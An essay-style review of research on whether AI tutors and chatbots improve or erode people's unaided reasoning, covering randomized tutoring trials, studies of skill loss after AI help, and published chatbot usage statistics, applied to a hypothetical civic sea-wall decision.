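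Conduct may be a better test, since acting on a conclusion usually means giving something up. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists, who reason about morality for a living, with other philosophers and with professors in other fields, on matters such as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and eating meat. About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not detectably different from the other groups. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both comparison groups on any issue.

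This suggests that skill in moral argument does little to change how people live. But the study was not a randomized trial, and the ethicists might have behaved worse without their training. In a later experiment, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned university students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Campus receipts showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who discussed meat and stayed at 52% among the others. Arguments can evidently change behaviour, at least for a while, but we can't tell from the receipts whether the students had reasoned well or had merely heard a persuasive case.

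Many value choices about the long term also require less self-control than giving up meat. A citizen who votes for the sea wall doesn't have to resist temptation every evening. People's conduct is therefore most useful for checking whether they meant what they said.

### What a convincing trial would measure

A trial could combine these measures so that each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. In the sea-wall case, researchers might randomly assign residents to reflect with an AI tool, to spend the same time with a good written briefing, or to do neither. Beforehand, everyone would complete an opinion survey and a knowledge test, and write a short argument about the wall.

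After the session, they would do all three again without the tool. The knowledge test would include facts that are awkward for each side. Participants would also write the best case for the position they reject, and people who hold that position would judge whether it was fair. Coders who didn't know which group a text came from would score the arguments for justification and complexity. If a language model helped with the scoring, it should come from a different developer than the tool, and people should check a sample. If residents also met in groups, the researchers could calculate the DRI from statements written independently of the tool, and use opinion mixing to see whether people had changed positions relative to one another in ways that a shift in the average didn't show.

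The most important test would come a few months later, again without AI. Participants would reconsider the wall after reading the strongest objection to their decision, then answer a value question the tool had never covered, such as how much a city should spend on preserving its old buildings. From their answers to the new question, researchers could tell whether participants had learned to reason or only remembered the arguments about sea walls. Researchers could also ask participants to divide a small payment between charities that help people now and charities that protect future generations, and compare the split with the values they had stated.

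The researchers should preregister the unaided argument on the new question as the main outcome, because it comes closest to what people would have to do when they face a value choice they had postponed. If the AI group did better than the briefing group on the day but no better months later, the tool would resemble Krakauer's calculator. If the AI group did worse at that later point than the group that received neither, that would support the erosion worry, however well the AI group had argued with the tool.

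## Do AI tutors teach people more than other lessons do?

Researchers have tested AI tutors in several large randomized trials, mostly in mathematics, science and programming. Students often learned at least as much from the tutor as from the lesson it replaced, as long as a teacher or the software got them to work with it. When students had to decide whether to ask for help, most rarely did, and the tutor added little measurable learning.

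### How a guided tutor works

An open chatbot answers whatever the user asks. Suppose a student has to work out how much a harm a century from now counts compared with the same harm today, at a discount rate of 1% a year. If she types in the question, the chatbot will probably give her the formula, the working and the answer, which is about 37%. She can copy all of it without learning why it is right.

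A guided tutor can run on the same language model, but its developers instruct it to withhold the answer, ask for the student's next step and respond to the particular error she makes. If she replies that the harm counts for nothing because a hundred years at 1% comes to 100%, the tutor could ask how much weight is left after the first year, and whether the second year's 1% comes off the original weight or the remainder. She can then work out that the weight keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

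To respond like this, the model needs more than the question. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial on Eedi, a British mathematics platform, in which the model also received the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor called NUMI that also limits how students can ask for help. A student who doesn't know how to start can press a button to get two possible first steps, one based on a common mistake. She has to pick one before NUMI explains anything. If she later gets the problem wrong, NUMI walks her through it step by step.

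Developers withhold answers because they worry that students will copy them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on later exams taken without it. A guided version avoided this harm.

Restrictions can also reduce learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. Some had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after first reading on their own, and others could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD compared with the textbook alone, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. The trial restricted when students could use the tutor, so it doesn't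 show that a tutor should hand out answers, but it is evidence against the idea that more restrictions always mean more learning.

### Trials in which students did well

In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin and colleagues tested an AI tutor on 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Each student took one lesson with the tutor and another in an active learning class, where students work on problems instead of only listening. The order was random. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports an average test score of 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. Compared with what they knew beforehand, students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson. They also spent less time on it, a median of 49 minutes against about 60 in class, according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian report on the research. Kestin's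 team had built the tutor for this course and arranged the material in stages for students to follow. Students took the test right after the lesson, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered by the end of term.

The Eedi trial compared AI with human tutors among 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools in May and June 2025. Whenever a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave her either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, with a person checking its messages. Students got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time after a session with LearnLM, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4, so LearnLM may have been no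 better.

Expert tutors read all 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted in that trial, and sent 76.4% of them unchanged or with one or two characters changed. They most often edited messages to adjust the pace of the conversation, because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. One tutor described students who had found the answer and wanted to leave while the model was still asking how they got it. The trial is good evidence that AI can help an expert tutor several students at once, but weaker evidence about what happens when no tutor is there to stop the questions.

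Google also ran a larger trial with Fab AI in Sierra Leone, covering 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms across 12 schools (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026, *Teaching with Gemini*). The researchers randomly assigned half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of the Gemini chatbot, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The students used Gemini 2.5 Pro at first and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks. In those lessons, teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons, though their teachers had received the same training.

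Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher at the end, enough to move the median student to about the 60th percentile. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488 SD. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which students had used Gemini. We can't attribute the whole gain to the model, because students in the Gemini classrooms also had tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson format.

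Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD that a student started above the average, so a student who started one SD below the average would have gained only about 0.06 SD.

Two more results from September 2026 are favourable. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) compared a tutoring platform called Medly with the usual revision for GCSE science, the exams that English students take at about 16. Students with Medly scored 0.33 SD higher. But only 644 of the 929 students who took the first test took the second, and the dropout rate was higher in the control group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%). The trial may exaggerate the benefit if the control group lost its stronger students, or understate it if it lost its weaker ones.

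*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with expert human tutors for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Students learned about equally well from both, though human tutors were ahead by 0.58 percentage points. The main analysis left out sessions where students barely interacted with the AI. Putting 184 of those sessions back narrowed the gap to 0.43 points, so the exclusions don't explain why it was so small.

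### Two years of Khanmigo

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, launched Khanmigo in 2023 as one of the first tutors in American schools to run on a large language model. Oreopoulos and Low's trial ran for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They believe it is the largest and longest experiment on an AI tutoring programme in public schools.

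The schools already held daily mathematics sessions for students who had fallen behind. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo available on the same screen. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but did not supply answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools also included some mathematics software.

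Students with Khanmigo practised on the site for about 30 minutes a week. Their scores rose by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term more than the control group's. The gain over a school year was about 0.06 SD for both years together and about 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practised more. A gain of 0.08 SD would move the median student to roughly the 53rd percentile. The second-year estimate and the per-term estimate for both years together were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the school-year estimate for both years together was not. Many students left the remedial sessions as they improved, which diluted the average. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a student who took part throughout the second year.

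The researchers would expect about the same gains from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. In an earlier study of the site, each hour of practice was associated with an average gain of 0.0047 SD, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. In the Tennessee trial, the gain per hour was 0.0072 SD. This comparison between different groups of schools is weaker evidence than a randomized one, but it suggests that Khanmigo added little.

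Khanmigo may have contributed so little because students seldom wrote to it. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students in the second year with their exercises. Of these students, 96% had written to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised. Even in sessions where she made a mistake, she wrote to it only 17% of the time.

| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
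|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to its question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret, because a student who types "48" may be making as little effort as possible or doing exactly what the tutor asked. Students explained their thinking or asked a question of their own in only about one message in seven.

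Students who mastered more skills on the site tended to score higher. Once Oreopoulos and Low took this into account, students who chatted more with Khanmigo scored no higher than others. The chats might still have raised scores by helping students master those skills.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor more prominent by having the chat open automatically soon after the page loaded, but students were no more likely to write to it than before. The organisation's leaders have since acknowledged that for most students Khanmigo had been "a non-event". They have redesigned it to join in during practice without being asked, but the change came too late for the trial.

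### What AI adds to the same exercises

The Khanmigo trial can't separate the effect of the tutor from that of the exercises, because students received both together. Oreopoulos and colleagues designed the NUMI experiment to separate the two. More than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee district spent a class period in March 2026 on videos and practice problems. Half, chosen at random, had the AI tutor, while the others saw a worked solution whenever they made a mistake.

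The researchers also required half the students to get three questions in a row right before moving on to the next part, a rule known as mastery progression. This was meant to give them a reason to understand their mistakes, since copying one answer would not help them with the next question. A week later, everyone took a short test on the topic they had practised and one they had not.

The mastery rule made students work much harder. Among students without AI, it raised the number of questions they completed in the first exercise by 4.6 and the share who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points. But it made no detectable difference to their scores a week later. Some students may have reached three in a row by guessing or by getting used to one kind of question.

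Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and completed fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right. Among students under the mastery rule, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the easier of the two kinds of question they had practised. They did no better than students without AI on the matching question from the other topic. The gain on the practised topic was small and only marginally statistically significant, but it came from a single lesson and was about as large as the benefit of having practised the topic at all.

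### Lower grades at Maryland

An optional tutor at the University of Maryland had the worst result. In autumn 2025, a team led by Jing Liu randomly assigned 30 instructors to teach with or without a study assistant on the university's course website. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructors chose. Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository*, an online catalogue of education studies, reports that access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD compared with sections of the same course that lacked it. Access also lowered students' participation on the course website by 0.90 SD.

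The fall was 4.12 points out of 100 among the 1,353 students in those sections, according to Playtech. Across all 2,379 students in the trial, it was 2.88 points, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Only 14.6% of students with access used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it just once. Nearly three-quarters of their requests were for answers, explanations or solutions, while 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

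Such low use makes the result hard to explain. If the whole drop came from students who used the assistant, each of them would have lost about 28 points on average (4.12 divided by 0.146). That is hardly believable for a tool that many opened only once, so something else must have contributed. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's own account, mentions that the assistant may have led students to spend less time with instructors and classmates. Instructors might also have changed how they taught, or differed in how strictly they marked. The trial is a serious warning against simply adding an AI tutor to a course, but it doesn't show that talking to one makes students learn less.

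Another university trial had a better outcome. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that AI improved learning when instructors designed how students would use it. The trial covered 42 instructors and 7,200 course enrolments over three semesters.

### Why the results differ

The trials asked rather different questions, as a comparison of their control groups and lengths makes clear:

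| Trial | Compared with | Length | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | Active-learning class | Two lessons | 4.4 against 3.6 on a test |
| Eedi | Human tutors | Two months | 66.2% against 60.7% on the next topic |
| Sierra Leone | Ordinary lessons | Eight weeks | +0.258 SD |
| Khanmigo | Usual remedial sessions | Two years | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| NUMI, mastery groups | Same exercises without AI | One lesson, test a week later | About +3 points on one practised question |
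| Maryland | Same courses without the assistant | One semester | −0.37 SD in final grades |

A tutor's measured benefit depends partly on what it is compared with. Oreopoulos and Low note that mathematics software has had its largest effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so Gemini had more room to help there than in Tennessee, where many students in the control group already had software that adjusted to their level. NUMI had the hardest comparison, because its control group got the same videos, problems and worked solutions.

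The length of a trial matters too, partly because it affects what the researchers test. A quiz on a single physics lesson can detect a small gain in that material. The Tennessee schools used a broad mathematics test that their students take every term, and a student might learn a lot about one topic without raising her score much. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the gain over eight weeks in Sierra Leone was larger than the gain over a year in Tennessee.

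The most important difference is probably who starts the conversation. At Harvard, working with the tutor was the lesson. On Eedi, a chat opened when a student made a mistake, and in Sierra Leone a teacher told the class to begin. With Khanmigo and the Maryland assistant, students mostly had to start the conversation themselves. According to *Teaching with Gemini*, 69% of students in the Gemini classrooms reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had requested, and students focused on getting direct answers in only 5% of conversations.

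Getting students to use a tutor may still not be enough. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in American elementary schools in which human tutors got children to spend more time on a literacy platform, but the children's reading did not improve. How students use the extra time also matters. The Hechinger Report covered an experiment in which nearly 800 Taiwanese high school students learned to program with the same AI tutor. Half worked through a fixed series of problems, while an algorithm chose each next problem for the others based on how they were doing. The second group practised for about twice as long and did better on the final exam.

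### From mathematics to value choices

These trials are fairly good evidence that AI tutors can help with the factual side of a value choice. A tutor that can teach percentages to 12-year-olds can probably teach a resident voting on the sea wall how a discount rate compounds, or what a 1% yearly chance of a flood means.

The method fits less well when facts can't settle the question. A mathematics tutor asks questions that lead to an answer it already has, and it treats any other answer as a mistake to diagnose. If it treated the view that future people matter less as a mistake too, it would be steering the resident towards its developer's opinion. A tutor for value questions would have to find gaps in her reasoning without aiming at a particular conclusion. None of these trials tested whether a model can do that.

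The gains also stayed close to what students had practised. NUMI helped students with one kind of question on the topic they had worked on, but it didn't help with the other topic. The new problems on Eedi came from the next unit in the same sequence. Settling questions of value that people have postponed requires skills that carry over much further.

We may learn more about value choices from the records of how students used these tutors than from their test scores. Students on Khan Academy saw their mistakes immediately, had time set aside to work on them, and could get help with one click, but they still mostly didn't ask for it. A resident thinking about future generations has neither that feedback nor a daily session for it. She might be more motivated than a 12-year-old in a remedial class. The Taiwanese students were too, but they had volunteered for their course.

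If civic questions followed the pattern in Sierra Leone, a tutor open to every voter would most help the users who already understood the issue best. But in Taiwan, beginners gained most from the personalised problems, so better-chosen exercises might prevent this.

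## What can people do once the AI is taken away?

An AI tool can improve someone's work without teaching her anything. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot to write her comment on the sea wall for a public consultation. The comment may be excellent, but nobody could tell from it how well she would answer a neighbour who asked at a meeting the next evening why the city should spend money on people who haven't been born.

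Krakauer's test would compare a person's score before they first used the tool with their score after losing it. Most experiments compare people who practised with AI to people who practised without it. These experiments can show that AI users learned less than they could have, but the worry about erosion is mainly about losing an ability people already had. This distinction matters less over several generations, because people who never learned to weigh reasons are no better prepared than people who forgot how.

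### Why help might leave people less able

People remember material better when they produce or recall it themselves, even if this slows the work at the time. A resident gets this practice by reconstructing the case for discounting from memory, but not by reading a chatbot's version.

AI can also change what people do after a mistake. A learner who gets a problem wrong normally goes back to look for the error, which is often when she learns most. If she can ask AI for the solution instead, she may stop looking for her errors.

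People may then fail to notice the loss, because a clear explanation is easy to follow and they can mistake following it for being able to give it. Someone who thinks she already understands discounting has little reason to study it further.

### A school experiment with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a study of nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher explained a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

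During practice, the control group had only textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same interface but had the correct solutions to the problems and followed teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers.

| Group | Practice, compared with control | Exam without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
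| GPT Base (open access) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (guided access) | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the control group's average. If the control group had averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores, so a teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have badly overestimated what those students had learned.

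In the chat logs, most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, which may explain why open access did harm. Those answers were right only 51% of the time, so some of the harm may have come from copying mistakes that newer models would rarely make in school mathematics. GPT Tutor combined hints with correct solutions, so we can't tell how much each helped. A more accurate model might do less harm, because students would copy correct working, or more harm, because they would have even less reason to check it.

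Students didn't notice the problem. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the control group. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

The exam came at the end of the same session, so it measured how much students had learned from a lesson. It doesn't show that anyone became worse at mathematics.

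### Giving up sooner

Other trials come closer to testing abilities that people already have. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports that, among 1,222 people, ten minutes of AI help lowered later performance in mathematics and reading. Participants were also more likely to give up once they lost the AI.

Nobody forgets how to read a passage after a few minutes with a chatbot, so reduced effort is a more likely explanation than lost skill. The researchers suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers and denies them the experience of working through difficulties. The drop in effort might wear off within an hour, but it could also become a habit. People would then practise less, and their skill might decline.

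How people used the AI seems to have mattered too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) report that participants who asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on unaided problems than those who asked for answers. But participants chose what to ask for, so those who asked for hints may have been more capable or motivated to begin with.

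### Gains that remained a week later

In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay about it. Half the students were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those used it, almost always choosing ChatGPT.

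Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%, on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, their lead was 3.9 points over a control average of 50%, about 54% of the initial gain, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068).

The 54% is a rough figure. The first test had five questions and the second had ten, and the two gains are not statistically distinguishable. Measured in standard deviations, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.21, which would mean about three-quarters remained. The first gain may also be too high, because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on that test. Without the students who admitted doing so, the first gain shrinks to 0.15 SD. Neither proctors nor students reported any violations on the second test, a week later.

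At the second session, students also wrote a new essay without AI. Graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 SD higher overall, but the difference was again not statistically significant. The clearest improvement was in the use of evidence. The essays are more relevant to reflection than the multiple-choice tests because students had to argue for a judgement, such as which barrier to expanding carbon capture was the most critical.

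Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs to see how students had used ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 61% had it explain things or otherwise worked with it, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. The students who only had it do the work submitted essays rated 1.5 SD above the control group's, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were rated slightly below the control group's. This matches the Turkish result, but this group was only about six people, and nobody assigned them to work that way.

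Experiments that assign people to different kinds of use give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six in which learners had the same AI tool but some were steered towards using it as a tutor, through hints, written guidance or a requirement to take notes. In four of the six, those learners scored higher on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

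They also pooled 14 earlier experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). So learning with AI does not usually leave people worse off once it is taken away, at least in experiments where they were trying to learn something. Many of those experiments used tutors designed for teaching, so the average may overstate the gain from ordinary chatbots.

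### What happens to the time saved

Bergh and Vassar (2026) found a less favourable result in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*. They gave computer science students in Sydney 30 minutes to solve three introductory programming problems. Some students could use ChatGPT, while the others could use Google with its AI features switched off. The analysis covered 55 students.

The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems and the Google group 69%. Everyone then answered ten questions about the work from memory, and the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. After 48 hours the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap hardly changed between the two tests, so the students with ChatGPT had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

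The first question asked students to recall a line of their own code. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any part of one, compared with 4% of the others. This is partly because students who let ChatGPT write the code had less of their own to remember. The questions also didn't test whether anyone could write a new program. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment in which AI improved the performance of beginners learning Python but made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

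Time may explain much of the difference between the Sydney and Middlebury results. At Middlebury, both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. In Sydney, the ChatGPT group averaged 16.4 minutes and the Google group 24.1. AI could therefore help people learn more per minute and still leave them knowing less if they use it to finish early. Contractor and Reyes make the same point about their own result, and don't expect widespread AI use to raise learning overall for that reason alone.

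Evidence from ordinary schoolwork fits this explanation. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes describe, exam scores fell mostly among the AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI got the same scores. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, and concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. That study was not an experiment, and four of its authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. FutureEd's *From the Field* points out that it is a working paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

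People who use AI to reflect on values are more likely to finish early than to use the time it saves for further thought. Nobody requires a resident to think about the sea wall for 35 minutes, and if a chatbot gives her a reasonable view in two minutes, she may well stop there.

The Sydney students who used ChatGPT also felt less responsible for their work. On average, they considered 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81% in the Google group. That may be harmless in a programming exercise, but a person who considers less than half of a moral view her own might not defend it for long or feel bound by it.

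### A Socratic tutor and what followed

Even if open access does harm, practice with a well-designed tutor might teach people to use an ordinary chatbot better. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university. For three lab sessions over six weeks, students used one of two randomly assigned tutors, both running on GPT-5. One, a Socratic tutor, answered questions with questions. The other checked whether the student's question was clear and showed some wish to understand. If not, it suggested better wordings before it would help.

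In the first session, students with the Socratic tutor did considerably worse on the programming tasks than the other group. They had caught up by the second, but they did not learn detectably more in either session. In the third, their test scores improved by 0.72 SD more than the other group's. But they had started that session 0.52 SD behind, so they finished only about 0.2 SD ahead. A group that happens to do badly on one test tends to do better on the next, which may account for part of the improvement.

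Afterwards, 52 of the students chose to use an unrestricted chatbot for a team project. Of the 29 who had worked with the Socratic tutor, 13 now mainly asked questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 from the other group. Teams with more of these students also did better in an oral exam than teams with more students who mainly asked the chatbot to fix errors. This is an encouraging sign that Socratic practice can carry over to a tool that gives answers, though it comes from a small group of volunteers.

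Brender and colleagues' trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether either tutor left students more capable than ordinary study would have. Students thought they learned more from the tutor that improved their questions, although about half the time they copied its suggested wording. If people choose their own tools for reflection, many may not choose one that makes them think.

### Skills that professionals already have

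Trained professionals have skills to lose, so studying them tests the worry about erosion more directly. The results Contractor and Reyes summarise are mixed. Senior patent lawyers who had worked with an AI drafting assistant did better unaided afterwards, but junior ones did not. Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test than those who had learned it without AI. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from comparing the AI's draft with what they would have written.

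The most worrying evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. But each doctor had done thousands of colonoscopies, so if AI did cause the fall, their experience didn't prevent it.

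### From these results to value choices

The studies cover short periods. The Turkish exam took place in the same session as the practice, Bergh and Vassar waited two days, and Contractor and Reyes waited a week. Even the Polish study covered only a few months. The worry about erosion concerns years of reliance. Over that time a small loss could grow or people could adapt, and none of these studies can show which would happen. They also didn't test whether people who had lost an ability could quickly regain it with practice.

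The tasks were also very different from moral judgement. Recognising bad advice may be the ability that matters most for a postponed value choice, but in one experiment listed by Stanford SCALE, people accepted ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations 55.9% of the time. Those who had first read a short text on AI literacy accepted them 48.7% of the time, which was not a significant improvement, and they also became more likely to distrust good advice. The experiment shows that people are currently poor at judging AI advice, but it doesn't show that using AI caused this.

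But judging an AI's work can be useful practice. In another trial in the same catalogue, students who evaluated AI solutions showed no significant difference in exam scores or course grades from students who solved the problems themselves. If the same were true of values, a resident might not need to write every argument about the sea wall herself, as long as she examined the chatbot's arguments closely enough to find their faults.

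The proposed causes of people's loss of skill probably would not all apply equally well to questions of value. Lack of practice would matter in any subject, and false confidence could be worse here, since no exam would correct it. The idea that people give up after an error is harder to apply, because people often don't know they have made an error in moral reasoning unless someone or something points it out.

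## Do people use AI to think or to get answers?

The experiments suggest that people learn more from AI when they use it to understand something than when they have it do the work for them. It therefore matters which of these people mostly do outside experiments. Most of the evidence comes from statistics that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on how people use their chatbots. People ask for information and explanations about as often as they ask for finished work, but there is much less sign that they use the answers to examine their own views.

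### What people ask ChatGPT for

For a 2025 study, OpenAI used a language model to sort ChatGPT messages into three groups. "Asking" means seeking information or clarification, "doing" means having ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task, and "expressing" means sharing views or feelings without wanting either. The messages came from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI classed 49% of them as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. The Independent reported 35% for doing, down from the year before, and about 14% for expressing. The two sets of figures probably cover different parts of the period.

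OpenAI concluded that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. But "asking" includes both a resident who asks what a discount rate is and one who asks how she should vote on the sea wall, and only the first has clearly kept the judgement for herself. "Doing" can also be part of reflection, as when someone has ChatGPT make a table of the arguments for and against the wall.

More recent data in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) show that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work, where asking is still the largest category. The underlying dataset, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), now runs to September 2026. It leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates how much people have AI do for them.

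Few ChatGPT messages are about the user's own life. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that 1.9% of messages in the 2025 study concerned relationships or personal reflection. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that about 10% involved tutoring. Still, 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is about 47 million, so even a rare use can involve many people.

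### Automation and augmentation on Claude

Anthropic has its own chatbot, Claude, sort conversations into five types, which it groups as automation or augmentation. A resident preparing a comment on the sea wall might use Claude in any of these ways:

| Type | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | She tells Claude to write the comment | Automation |
| Feedback loop | She has Claude write it, then asks for a friendlier tone | Automation |
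| Task iteration | She and Claude develop the comment together | Augmentation |
| Validation | She writes it herself and asks Claude to check it | Augmentation |
| Learning | She asks Claude to explain discounting | Augmentation |

In data from November 2025, Anthropic classed 52% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer website, as augmentation and 45% as automation. Automation had been ahead in the report before that. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and Anthropic's developer interface between 5 and 12 February 2026. Augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly, to 53% according to PPC Land. The split has stayed close to even, and changes this small may only reflect who was using Claude that week. For example, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between the two samples, partly because some students were on holiday.

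People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with it, and much less likely to hand the task over. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that people will think less as they get used to AI. But Anthropic's comparison leaves out people who gave up on Claude within six months, and early users may have been unusually engaged from the start.

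Students handed work to AI about as often as other people did. For a 2025 report, Anthropic filtered about a million conversations down to roughly 575,000 academic ones, according to Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching*. The Decoder reports that 47% of these were "direct", meaning the student wanted a solution or a text with little back-and-forth. Computer science students made up 38.6% of the users but only 5.4% of American students, so the 47% figure may not apply to students in general. A direct request can also be sensible, such as when a student has forgotten a formula.

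In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what Claude produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). In personal conversations, recommendations (22%) were nearly as common as explanations (25%).

### Revising an answer and questioning it

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 and found that in 85.7% of them users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. But the sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out everyone who took the first answer and stopped. The measure is also weak evidence of thinking, because a request for a friendlier tone would seem to count as refining one's work here, while the Economic Index would class the same request as automation.

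Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they refined its work. When Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code, users gave more instructions but were less likely to notice missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (by 3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points). Anthropic suggests that people may trust work that looks finished, though they might also have tested it somewhere else. If polish does make people check less, a well-formatted briefing on the sea wall could get less scrutiny than a rough one.

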